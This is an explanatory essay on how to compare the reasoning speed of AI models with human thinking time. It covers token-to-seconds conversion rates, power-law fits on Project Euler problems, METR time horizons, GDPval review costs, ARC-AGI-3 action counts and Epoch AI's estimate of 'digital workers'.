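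A correlation only measures how closely the points follow a line, so multiplying every token count by ten doesn't change it. The conversion rate, the number of model tokens that correspond to one second of human thinking on the same problems, depends on the line's slope. Here it is 50 tokens per second of human thinking for the first model and 500 for the second.

### Fitting the line

Researchers could estimate the rate in five steps:

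1. Choose problems that are new to both the people and the model, so that neither can answer from memory.
2. Time people on each problem, and subtract the time they spend reading it and entering the answer.
3. Give the model the same problems and count the tokens it writes when it answers correctly.
4. Fit a curve that relates the token counts to the human times.
5. Divide the tokens by the model's serving speed, the number of tokens it writes per second, to turn them into seconds.

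The third step takes many runs because a model's traces vary in length from run to run. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, the correlation with human times stabilized only after averaging 19 runs for GPT-OSS-20B, 18 for Qwen3-32B and 8 for DeepSeek-R1.

A convenient curve for the fourth step is a power law, which becomes a straight line when both axes are logarithmic:

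$$\text{tokens} = k\,T^{\,b}$$

*T* is the human time in seconds, and *k* is the number of tokens the model writes on a problem that takes a person one second. The exponent *b* sets how steeply the tokens rise. If *b* is 1, a problem that takes people twice as long takes twice as many tokens, and if *b* is 2, it takes four times as many. With a serving speed of *v*, the model needs *kT<sup>b</sup>*/*v* seconds, so

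$$\text{speed ratio} = \frac{T}{k\,T^{\,b}/v} = \frac{v\,T^{\,1-b}}{k}$$

Here is an invented example with *k* = 40, *b* = 1.5 and *v* = 100 tokens a second:

| Human time | Tokens | Model's time | Speed ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 s | 320 | 3.2 s | 1.25 |
| 6.25 s | 625 | 6.25 s | 1 |
| 100 s | 40,000 | 400 s | 0.25 |

The model is 1.25 times as fast as a person on the 4-second problem but takes four times as long on the 100-second one. *T* drops out of the formula only if *b* is 1, which leaves a single ratio of *v*/*k* for all problems. For any other exponent, a speed ratio means little without the length of the problem. Faster hardware would raise *v* and improve every ratio by the same factor without changing *k* or *b*, so this method separates the number of steps from the speed of each step.

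Dividing the number of tokens by the serving speed estimates running time well when a model only writes. In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025), running time on DeepSeek's own service followed the number of tokens almost perfectly, at 0.0473 seconds per token (about 21 tokens a second), plus a constant for each run. The estimate is poor when the model also uses tools, because running them and waiting for them takes extra time. *AlphaDiana* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-27B wrote 24.6% fewer tokens on competition mathematics inside a software framework called OpenCode than when it answered directly, but took 49.6% longer, or about twice as much time per token. *cua-speedrun* (2026), which times models that operate a computer, therefore divides the number of tokens by 100 a second and adds the time spent in the computer environment.

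### Do models fall behind on longer problems?

In September 2025, the mathematician Timothy Gowers suggested that machines search for short proofs quickly, but that their search time grows much more steeply with proof length than a mathematician's does. In the power law, *b* would then be above 1, as in the invented example.

Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, tested this on 50 problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that usually require some programming and have a single number as the answer. The site records how long after a problem's publication each user first submits the right answer, and Holmes and Schmitt took the geometric mean of the five fastest times for each problem. They fitted the power law to 25 configurations. Each configuration was a model at a particular effort setting, and some included extra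 software that let the model retry or break up the problem.

The exponent relating token use to human solving time was below 1 for 20 of the 25 configurations. It was 0.722 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.644 for GPT-5.4 and 0.467 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and the 90% intervals for all three lie below 1. At 0.644, a problem that takes people ten times as long needs about 4.4 times as many tokens, so the model gets faster relative to people as problems get longer. All five configurations with an exponent above 1 used extra software, and most of their estimates are very uncertain.

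This is good evidence against Gowers's prediction on these puzzles, but it doesn't show that the models' thinking slows less than people's as problems get harder. In Holmes and Schmitt's example, a person thinks about a problem for 30 minutes and programs for two hours, while a model thinks for 45 minutes and programs for 15. The model finishes 2.5 times as fast, although it spends one and a half times as long thinking. If harder problems involve more programming, the models' faster programming lowers the exponent regardless of how fast they think.

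Unnecessary checking could also lower the exponent. Suppose a model writes 5,000 tokens of checks on every problem, plus 20 for each second a person would need. It writes 7,000 tokens on a 100-second problem and 205,000 on a 10,000-second one. A power law through those two points has an exponent of 0.73, even though each extra second of human time adds 20 tokens. Holmes and Schmitt consider this explanation too, but most research on such "overthinking" concerns much easier questions, so they can't say how large the effect is here.

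### Comparing what one more step adds

Sternberg separated out fixed time by measuring how much time each extra digit added, and the same approach works for tokens. In an invented example, people take 3, 5 and 7 seconds to add two, three and four numbers, and a model writes 150, 190 and 230 tokens. Each extra number adds 2 seconds for a person and 40 tokens for the model, so the conversion rate is 20 tokens per second of human thinking. At 100 tokens a second, the model writes those 40 tokens in 0.4 seconds, which makes it 5 times as fast as a person. Dividing the total times instead gives a ratio of 2 when adding two numbers and about 3 when adding four, because the model's fixed 70 tokens are a larger share of its total on short problems than the fixed part of the human time is.

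One could do the same with an extra premise in a logic problem or an extra move in a puzzle. The subtraction removes whatever stays the same across problems, such as reading the instructions, typing the answer and a model's opening phrases. It doesn't remove the time a person takes to read the extra number or the tokens a model uses to copy it. Adding a carry instead of a number avoids this problem.

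The method assumes that the extra step adds the same work each time and doesn't change the rest of the solution. But a person given ten numbers may start looking for pairs that make 100, and a model may start checking its total twice. In either case the line bends, which is a reason to test at least three lengths. Slopes and power laws also measure slightly different things. In the example with *b* = 1.5, the model writes an average of 400 tokens per second of human time on a 100-second problem, but one more second of human time adds about 600 tokens.

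Hu and Wang come close to such a comparison by contrasting sums of two numbers with sums of three. But they tested whether the harder sums took more seconds and tokens, not how many more, so their results don't include a conversion rate.

### Tokens per unit of work

A model can look slow just because it is wordy. To account for differences between problems, *Beyond Accuracy* (Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues, 2026) divides the number of tokens a model writes by the amount of work each problem contains. Its main test, CogniLoad, describes several people and then lists 20 to 250 changes, for example that everyone in green socks now listens to jazz. The test ends with a question about one person. A solver who follows only that person has to check the conditions for every change and make the changes that apply. Each check or change counts as one unit of work.

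The 25 models wrote between 13.7 and 127.0 tokens per unit, a ninefold range. MiMo-7B-RL wrote the fewest but got only 6% of the answers right, so a low figure is a sign of efficient thinking only if the answers are correct. Among the five most accurate models, the figure ranged from about 20 for OpenAI's o3 to 53 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These averages give every problem equal weight. Kaiser and colleagues use a second number, κ (kappa), to describe how the tokens per unit change with the size of the problem:

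$$\text{mean tokens} = \text{mean work} \times \text{mean tokens per unit} \times \kappa$$

If a model writes 3,000 tokens on a problem with 100 units of work and 9,000 on one with 900, it writes 30 tokens per unit on the first and 10 on the second, an average of 20. Over both problems together, it writes 12,000 tokens for 1,000 units, or 12 per unit, so κ is 12/20 = 0.6, close to o3's actual result. All 25 models had a κ below 1, which means they used fewer tokens per unit on the larger problems. They may have worked more efficiently or skipped some of the work. Giving up early can't be the whole explanation, since wrong answers that ran to completion were on average 1.23 times as long as right ones.

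Kaiser and colleagues did not test people, but their units would allow a direct comparison. If a person needed 2 seconds per unit and o3 wrote 100 tokens a second, o3 would be 10 times as fast at 20 tokens per unit and 17 times as fast at 12. The person's pace could also change with the size of the problem, so one would have to average the person's speed and o3's in the same way.

The correction works only within one kind of test. For GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, a unit is a step in the reference solution, and for a test of logical proofs, it is a level of depth in the proof. Kaiser and colleagues warn that these units aren't comparable. For tests without a natural unit, they use the fewest tokens any model wrote to get the right answer. This is useful for ranking models, but it can't serve as a unit for people because it compares one model's wordiness with another's.

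### Stopping everyone at the same point

Tokens that a model writes after it has effectively settled on an answer lengthen its trace without helping it. Stopping the model early can show how many tokens it needs. In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) cut off traces at fixed lengths and counted the option the model then gave the highest probability as its answer. If the model had already finished, they kept the answer it gave. They used 198 graduate-level science questions and 500 questions from a broader test with up to ten options each.

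On the broader test, Qwen3-14B got 50.4% right without a reasoning trace, 60.0% after 512 tokens of reasoning, 70.8% after 2,048 and 76.6% after 8,192. Letting it finish reasoning raised accuracy only to 76.8%.

We can use a curve like this to compare a model with people at equal accuracy. Suppose people take a minute per question and get 71% right. The model reaches that accuracy at about 2,048 tokens, which take 20 seconds at 100 tokens a second, so it is about three times as fast. If people got only 60% right in the same minute, the model would need only 512 tokens and would be about 12 times as fast. The one-minute figure for people is made up, and people would need time limits too, since they may also keep thinking after they have settled on an answer.

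Carlon and colleagues also tested whether ways of shortening a trace improve the reasoning or only end it sooner. A prompt that stated a token limit and asked for concise reasoning shortened Qwen3-14B's traces by 12% to 17%. But at the same cut-off points, the model's accuracy changed little and in no consistent direction. Such a prompt would raise an estimated speed ratio by 14% to 20%, even though the model makes hardly any more progress with a given number of tokens.

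An instruction to be concise and have a usable answer early had a larger effect. Accuracy after 512 tokens rose from 59.7% to 63.5%, partly because more traces had finished by then. But it also rose by 2.7 percentage points among pairs of runs in which neither had finished, so the unfinished reasoning seems to have improved a little. The benefit after 2,048 tokens was too small to be sure of.

For the two GPT-OSS models, the researchers compared complete traces at low or medium effort with high-effort traces cut off at the same length. The lower settings were 14.5 to 26.3 percentage points more accurate. Most of that advantage after 512 tokens came from runs that had already finished at the lower setting. High-effort runs could reach higher accuracy if they were allowed to finish.

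### How estimates go wrong

Failing to subtract reading time from the human figures can reverse a conclusion. In Davidson's experiment with hate speech, people took 31% longer over the harder decisions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 51% more tokens. Without subtracting reading time, the exponent is log 1.51 / log 1.31, or about 1.5, so the model would fall behind people as decisions get harder. But suppose an easy decision takes 10 seconds and a harder one takes 13.1, with 5 seconds of each spent reading. Thinking time then rises from 5 seconds to 8.1, and the exponent falls to 0.85. One warning sign is that the length of the text predicts how long people take. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* controls for length statistically, which corrects the correlation but doesn't measure how many seconds people spent thinking. To measure thinking time,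 researchers would have to time people who read the same text without solving the problem.

Leaving out failed attempts makes a model look faster. On Project Euler, the median failed attempt used about 2.5 times as many tokens as the median successful one. If a model succeeds half the time and writes 10,000 tokens when it succeeds and 25,000 when it fails, a correct answer takes 35,000 tokens on average rather than 10,000. Holmes and Schmitt therefore divide all the tokens a model wrote on a problem by its number of correct answers. This departs from the third step above, but it seems better when someone can check the answers and rerun the model. Leaving out people's failures as well doesn't cancel the error, because *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) reports that failed attempts at grid puzzles tend to be long for models and short for people. A sharp drop in the ratio when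 failures are included is a sign of this error.

Even when researchers include failures, they must decide how to treat problems that a model almost never solves. Holmes and Schmitt used only problems that a model solved at least half the time. For GPT-5.4, the exponent rose from 0.644 to 0.752 when they lowered that minimum to a quarter, and fell to 0.510 when they raised it to three quarters.

Pauses in human work make people look slower than they are. The Project Euler clock keeps running while people sleep, and it starts before some of them have seen the problem. The typical time was 16 minutes for the fastest solver, 26 for the fastest five and over three hours for the fastest fifty. GPT-5.4's fitted line gives about 34,000 tokens for a typical problem, or 340 seconds at 100 tokens a second. At that rate, GPT-5.4 is 2.8 times as fast as the fastest solver and 34 times as fast as the fastest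 fifty. Some of the difference between these ratios reflects skill, but the time keeps growing as more people are included, which suggests that many of them weren't working continuously. Pauses matter less in a short online experiment, and the abductive reasoning study removed seven of its 127 participants for answering implausibly fast or apparently leaving the computer.

Changing the effort setting changes *k*, and possibly *b*, while the model's name stays the same. The effect was negligible on arithmetic in Hu and Wang's tests, but on the harder questions that Carlon and colleagues used, responses finished noticeably earlier at lower settings. An estimate should state the setting, and if two laboratories get different rates for the same model, the setting is one of the first things to check.

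If the data cover only a few types of task, the fitted exponent can also be wrong for all of them. Suppose a model writes 20 tokens per second of human time on sums and 80 on grid puzzles, with an exponent of 1 within each type. If sums take people 5 seconds and grids take 120, a line through the two averages runs from 100 tokens to 9,600 and has an exponent of about 1.4. Token use would seem to grow faster than human time on longer problems, when the model only uses more tokens per second on grids. Fitting each type separately or leaving out one type at a time would reveal this.

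Training adds to the uncertainty. *Performative Thinking?* (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on the steps of a route-finding program and found only a loose link between the length of their traces and the complexity of the problem. A conversion rate measured on one type of problem may therefore not hold for another type if the model learned to write more or less on it.

Noise makes all of these faults harder to spot. When human times are unreliable, the fitted line becomes too flat, and the result depends on which quantity is being predicted. In Davidson's single decisions, neither direction gives an exponent that can be trusted. A 1% longer trace went with a 0.09% to 0.28% longer human response time, and inverting that relationship would give an exponent between about 3.6 and 11. But predicting tokens from human times in the same data gives an exponent of at most about 0.4, because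 the correlations are no higher than 0.19 and the two slopes multiply to roughly the square of the correlation.

Even where token counts rise with human time overall, they may be a poor guide to how long a single problem would take a person. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compared the tokens used on 500 programming tasks with experts' ratings of how long each would take a person. The rank correlation was 0.32, and 11.1% of the tasks rated at more than an hour used fewer tokens than the average task rated at under 15 minutes.

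### Is there a rate for a current model?

No published study appears to give a defensible conversion rate for a current model. The correlation studies don't report the fitted line, and Kaiser and colleagues have no human times. Holmes and Schmitt come closest, because they publish both numbers of the power law, although they interpret only the exponent. With an assumed serving speed of 100 tokens a second, their figures give the following speed ratios:

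| Model | *k* | *b* | 10-minute problem | 2-hour problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 300 | 0.644 | 3.3 | 7.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 240 | 0.722 | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1,400 | 0.467 | 2.2 | 8.1 |

The comparison gives only a rough estimate that these models, all from the first months of 2026 or shortly before, think two to eight times as fast as very good human solvers. The human times include programming and possibly breaks, and the token counts leave out the time spent running code, which the models could do up to 200 times per attempt. Both make the models look faster than they are. In the other direction, some of the solvers may have used AI themselves, and the five fastest of all the site's users are a much harder standard than one skilled person working through all 50 problems.

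The serving speed is also a guess, and halving it would halve every ratio in the table. Human time accounts for only about half of the variation in the logarithm of the token counts, so the ratio on any one problem could be very different from those in the table. The table is a rough estimate of how quickly models finish Project Euler problems, and it can't separate the thinking from the programming.

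## What does timing whole tasks reveal about speed?

The Project Euler times in the previous section include both thinking and programming, and no conversion rate can separate the two. For many purposes, we don't need to separate them or use a unit of reasoning at all. We can choose a task, set a standard for the result, and compare how long a person and a machine take to meet it.

If we time whole tasks, we don't have to decide whether a forward pass equals a cycle of thought or whether a chess player's intuition counts as reasoning. Humans and machines can each use whatever method suits them. The measured time also includes false starts, tool use and checking, which matter to anyone waiting for the result.

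The ratio can't show whether the machine thought faster, took fewer steps or just typed faster. It also applies only to the task that was timed, and it can't be calculated if the machine never reaches the standard.

### A time horizon is not a running time

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, publishes the best-known figures that express AI ability in hours. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that it completes with a stated probability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the horizon as a measure of how difficult a task is, and explains that a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours or needs two hours to finish.

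METR calculates an AI agent's 50% horizon using over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, it pays professionals to attempt the task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each task six times with the agent, a model that can use tools and work through many steps, and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. If the curve falls to 50% at tasks that take people two hours, the agent's 50% horizon is two hours.

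This calculation doesn't include the agent's own running time. If an operator moved the model to chips half as fast, it would take longer on every task, but its horizon would stay the same unless some runs hit the time limit. Two models with the same horizon could therefore differ in speed by a factor of ten.

METR reports that when agents complete a task successfully, they are "typically several times faster" than people. This is partly because they write code faster, but METR attributes it largely to agents taking fewer actions. They can often write a program in one go instead of revising it repeatedly, and they need to look up less. METR doesn't publish exact times because these vary greatly with the company serving the model and how the agent is set up.

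The human times in this comparison are probably too long. METR's contractors have about five years of relevant experience on average, but they start each task without knowing the project. Someone who works on the same code every day would be quicker. If that person needed half as long, an agent that looked six times as fast would be three times as fast.

The restriction to successful attempts matters more. METR reports that a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and sometimes succeeded on the rest.

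Here is what this could do to a speed ratio, with invented times. Take one task of each kind, and suppose that each takes a person 120 minutes and that every attempt by the agent takes 20. On the task it always solves, the agent is six times as fast. On the one it solves half the time, it needs two attempts on average, so it is three times as fast. On the last one it has no speed, and a person has to do the work after the agent's failed attempt:

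$$20 + 40 + (20 + 120) = 200\ \text{minutes}$$

A person working alone would need 360 minutes for the three tasks, so using the agent first makes the whole job 1.8 times as fast. Even this estimate is generous, because it assumes that someone can tell immediately whether an attempt succeeded and knows when to stop retrying.

### What checking does to a ninetyfold lead

Professional work usually takes time to check. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, tested models on tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing spreadsheets, slides and design files. Experts with an average of 14 years' experience supplied the tasks and their own finished work. Other experts then compared the models' work with the human version without being told which was which.

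For 220 of these tasks, the average human time was 404 minutes. GPT-5 was 90 times as fast, at about four and a half minutes per task, and older models were faster still. The claim that AI does expert work about 100 times faster than people comes from these figures. Patwardhan and colleagues call this the naive ratio because it ignores the quality of the work and the time needed to put it to use.

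They also calculated what happens if an expert tries the model once, checks the result, and does the task from scratch if the model's work isn't good enough. With *M* for the model's time, *R* for the review, *H* for the human time and *w* for the model's win rate, the share of tasks on which graders preferred its work to the expert's, the expected time is

$$M + R + (1 - w)H = 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 \times 404 \approx 360\ \text{minutes}$$

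That is 1.12 times as fast as the expert alone. If the expert instead keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough, the ratio is 1.39.

| Model | Win rate | Naive ratio | One attempt, then redo | Attempts until one succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

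The corrections reverse the models' order. GPT-4o was the fastest by the naive ratio, but using it would have slowed the experts down because they would have spent nearly two hours checking work they usually had to replace.

GPT-5's speed hardly affects the ratio. If the model had taken no time at all, the ratio for one attempt would have risen only from 1.12 to 1.14. Even if its work had always been good enough, the time spent reviewing it would have limited the ratio to about 3.6.

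These corrected ratios are also flawed, and several of the flaws make the model look slower than it is. The 109 minutes come from experts who ranked two or more pieces of work, so checking one piece might take less time. Human experts' work often needs review too, but the calculation leaves that out. The calculation also assumes the model's work must be redone unless it is better than the expert's, although equally good work would normally be acceptable.

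The last of these makes a large difference. Other experts who reviewed GPT-5's losing entries most often judged them acceptable but weaker than the human version, and rated roughly 29% as bad or catastrophic. If an expert redid only that share of the tasks GPT-5 didn't win, the expected time would fall to about 185 minutes, making the process 2.2 times as fast. The same model with the same running time can be 90, 2.2 or 1.12 times as fast, depending on how much checking is counted and what standard the work must meet.

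Other faults favour the model. The calculation doesn't include the cost of a disastrous mistake that gets through, and about 3% of GPT-5's losing entries were catastrophic. The tasks also came with full instructions, and GPT-5 did worse when the researchers left out some of the context. The human times are less certain than the others, because experts reported them from memory, although other experts checked them. (The paper's summary of the same 220 tasks gives an average of 9.49 hours instead of 404 minutes. With that figure, the naive ratio would be about 127.)

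GPT-5 is now more than a year old, and newer models may well win more often. But according to EconoTimes (2026), OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, so we can't update the calculation for that model. A hypothetical model with an 80% win rate and the same times would be 2.1 times as fast after one attempt and any redoing.

Waiting for other people also limits how much faster a machine can finish a long project. METR (2026) points out that its tasks are self-contained, whereas most human work that takes months requires collaboration. If a project takes 100 days and people spend 40 of them waiting for one another, a machine that did everything else instantly would still need 40 days, so it would finish only 2.5 times as fast.

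### Reading a speed ratio off two curves

So far, work has counted as either good enough or not. But on many tasks the result keeps improving with more time, so the comparison depends on how much time is allowed.

RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems from 2024, is the classic example of how the gap between humans and machines can change with the time allowed. According to *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post*, its problems are designed so that most human experts can make progress in eight hours. When experts and AI agents each had two hours, the agents scored four times as high. With a total of 32 hours, the agents scored half as high as the experts. The agents of 2024 are long out of date, and current ones would probably keep their lead for longer, but the results still show why a single ratio can mislead.

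Both of these figures compare scores after the same amount of time, so neither is a speed ratio. A speed ratio compares the times people and the agent take to reach the same score. Calculating it requires a curve for each, showing how the score rises with time.

In an invented example, people score 0.10 after two hours and 1.20 after 32 hours, while an agent scores 0.40 and 0.60 at the same times. The ratios between the human and agent scores match those in RE-Bench. The table shows when people and the agent reach a given score.

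| Score to reach | Person | Agent | Speed ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.30 | 4 h | 0.5 h | 8 |
| 0.40 | 6 h | 2 h | 3 |
| 0.50 | 8 h | 8 h | 1 |
| 0.60 | 10 h | 32 h | 0.31 |
| 1.20 | 32 h | not within 32 h | none |

After two hours, the agent has four times the person's score, but it is only three times as fast at reaching that score. It is eight times as fast as the person at producing a rough result, but takes more than three times as long to produce a good one.

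Comparing times also avoids a problem with score ratios, which depend on where the scale sets its zero. If the designers of the test added 1 to every score, the agent's lead after two hours would shrink from a factor of 4 (0.40 against 0.10) to about 1.3 (1.40 against 1.10). Each side would still take the same time to reach a given quality, so a speed ratio requires only that the scale rank results correctly.

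The curves can also show the effect of faster hardware. If the agent did everything twice as fast, each ratio in the table would double, but there would still be no ratio for a score of 1.20. This agent gains 0.10 each time its working time quadruples. At that pace it would need about 131,000 hours, or 15 years, to get from nothing to 1.20, and doubling its speed would only cut this to 7.5 years. An agent whose curve flattens needs a better method or more ability to catch up.

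Drawing both curves takes a lot of data. Carlon and colleagues plotted an accuracy curve for Qwen3-14B, but nobody timed people on the same questions under several time limits. GDPval has only one point on the human side, the finished work that each expert handed in. An estimate from such data holds for one level of quality and doesn't show whether the machine would be faster or slower at producing rougher or better work.

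### Counting moves instead of minutes

Another way to compare whole tasks is to count the solver's actions instead of measuring the time taken. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark of unfamiliar games that does this. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and has to work out, without instructions, what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The grid changes only when the player acts, so a player loses nothing by thinking slowly.

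An action is a key press, a click on a cell or an undo. Anything a model does internally, such as writing a reasoning trace, doesn't count. For each level of a game, the Foundation divides a human baseline by the number of actions the model took, then squares the result. If the baseline is 10, a model that needs 20 actions gets 25% for that level, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. Later levels have more weight, and a level that the model doesn't complete scores zero.

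The baseline comes from members of the public who each played a game once, usually about ten per game. It was originally the second-best player's count on each level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Foundation later changed it to the median, partly because a lucky early choice could make the second-best result almost unbeatable. But the median includes only people who completed the level. In one public game, 2 of 14 players finished every level, so the baseline for its last level describes unusually successful players.

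When the Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The harness is the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories.

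Earlier results are comparable only if they come from the same harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 38.3% with OpenAI's own settings, which also retain reasoning.

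A score can't be read as a ratio of actions, because Astra could have got 62.7% by completing every level with about 26% more actions than the human baseline, or by playing efficiently on some levels and failing others. The action counts are more informative. At its maximum effort setting in the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

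This takes hardware speed out of the comparison, since a faster chip doesn't change which key the model presses. But it also takes out thinking time, so a model that thinks for an hour before each move gets the same score as one that makes the same moves at once. The Foundation aims to measure how much experience a solver needs before it understands something new, which is close to Chollet's idea of intelligence. It doesn't claim to measure speed in the sense used here.

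A model can need fewer actions than people and still take longer. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes an agent that played the 25 public games in 8.2 hours and completed 143 of the 183 levels. On the typical completed level, it used 0.77 times as many actions as the human baseline. But 8.2 hours is nearly 20 minutes per game, while people's successful attempts had a median of 8.1 minutes. That makes the agent at most 0.41 times as fast, even though it left more than a fifth of the levels unfinished. If some of the games ran at the same time, it took even longer over each one. (The human figure covers all the games the Foundation tried out, not just the public ones, so the comparison is rough.)

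In a second example, Astra finished about 3.66 times faster with the Provider Adapter harness than with the Standard harness, and used 49% fewer tokens, on the combinations of game and effort setting that it solved with both. Halving the tokens explains a factor of about two, so something else must explain the remaining factor of 1.9.

OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* suggests part of the reason. GPT-5.6 Sol spent less time thinking before each action when it could keep its earlier reasoning, because it no longer had to work out the game again every turn. A person who forgot their reasoning after every key press would also be slow. Changing what a model retains between turns can therefore make it several times faster without new weights or a faster chip.

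Action counts also depend on how the game is presented. *DiG-bench* (2026) rebuilt five of the public games in text. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4% on the original benchmark's semi-private games at release, completed every level of all five, and people no longer needed fewer steps. The public games are easier than the semi-private ones, and the text versions could not reproduce some of the spatial puzzles exactly, but the result suggests that part of the early human advantage came from seeing the grid rather than reasoning about it.

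People and models may also have different reasons to save actions. The Foundation paid participants $5 for each game they solved and gave them 90 minutes to solve as many as they could. Pressing a few keys to see what happens is often quicker than working out what will happen. A person who does this uses more actions to save time, but looks inefficient when measured by action count.

### Seven million digital workers

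The last approach converts the total work that a company's models do into an equivalent number of people. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimates that OpenAI had enough hardware in 2025 for about 7 million "digital workers" on the tasks its models could do. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, calls the estimate speculative.

It first estimates how many tokens GPT-5 produced in a day, in two ways:

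- OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100 chips for running models, which could perform about 10<sup>25</sup> operations a day. A token needs 100 to 600 billion operations, so the chips could produce roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.
- ChatGPT sent about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, that is 16 trillion tokens, and other software using the model adds a quarter, for a total of 20 trillion.

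Combining the two gives a median of about 19 trillion tokens a day.

The next step is to decide how many tokens equal a person's working day, and estimates differ. One method uses the rate of 380 words a minute that Steinhardt took from Korba's experiment on inner speech. Over eight hours, that is about 240,000 tokens, so 19 trillion tokens would equal about 80 million workers.

The other method uses METR's tasks. GPT-5 typically needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens for a task that takes a person an hour. Eight hours of such work would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, which gives an estimate of 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two methods to get its median of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

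The second method seems better, because it compares finished work instead of treating a model's token as equal to a token of human thought. The first also depends heavily on the rate chosen for human thought. With Gilmore's thought-hour of 10,000 tokens, the same calculation would give about 240 million workers. One could also divide the chips' capacity by an estimate of the brain's, as Erdil did. At 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, OpenAI's hardware would equal only about 100,000 brains. (Epoch AI describes this as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but 7 million is only 70 times as many.)

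Each figure is an estimate of throughput. At 19 trillion tokens a day, OpenAI's hardware produced about 220 million tokens a second. That could be 2.2 million copies of the model writing 100 tokens a second each, or 22 million copies writing 10. Both would give the same number of digital workers, but each copy in the first case would be ten times as fast. Epoch AI acknowledges in a note that it glossed over how fast the systems run.

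The number of workers differs from the number of copies because a person works eight hours a day, while a copy can run for 24. A copy running at human speed would do three people's daily work and count as three workers, though it would think no faster than any of them.

Seven million workers would not finish one person's task 7 million times faster. Similarly, when METR measures task length, it counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could divide them up. A task is long in METR's sense only if the later parts depend on the earlier ones, as when fixing one bug in a program reveals another.

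The speed of one copy depends on how many tokens it needs for a task and how many it writes per second. If GPT-5 needs 100,000 tokens for an hour of human work and writes 100 a second, it finishes in about 17 minutes, 3.6 times as fast as the person. If it needs a million, it takes 2.8 hours and is 0.36 times as fast. The first speed fits METR's statement that agents are several times faster on the tasks they complete. The second speed may be too low, because an agent's total can include text that it reads, and a model reads much faster than it writes.
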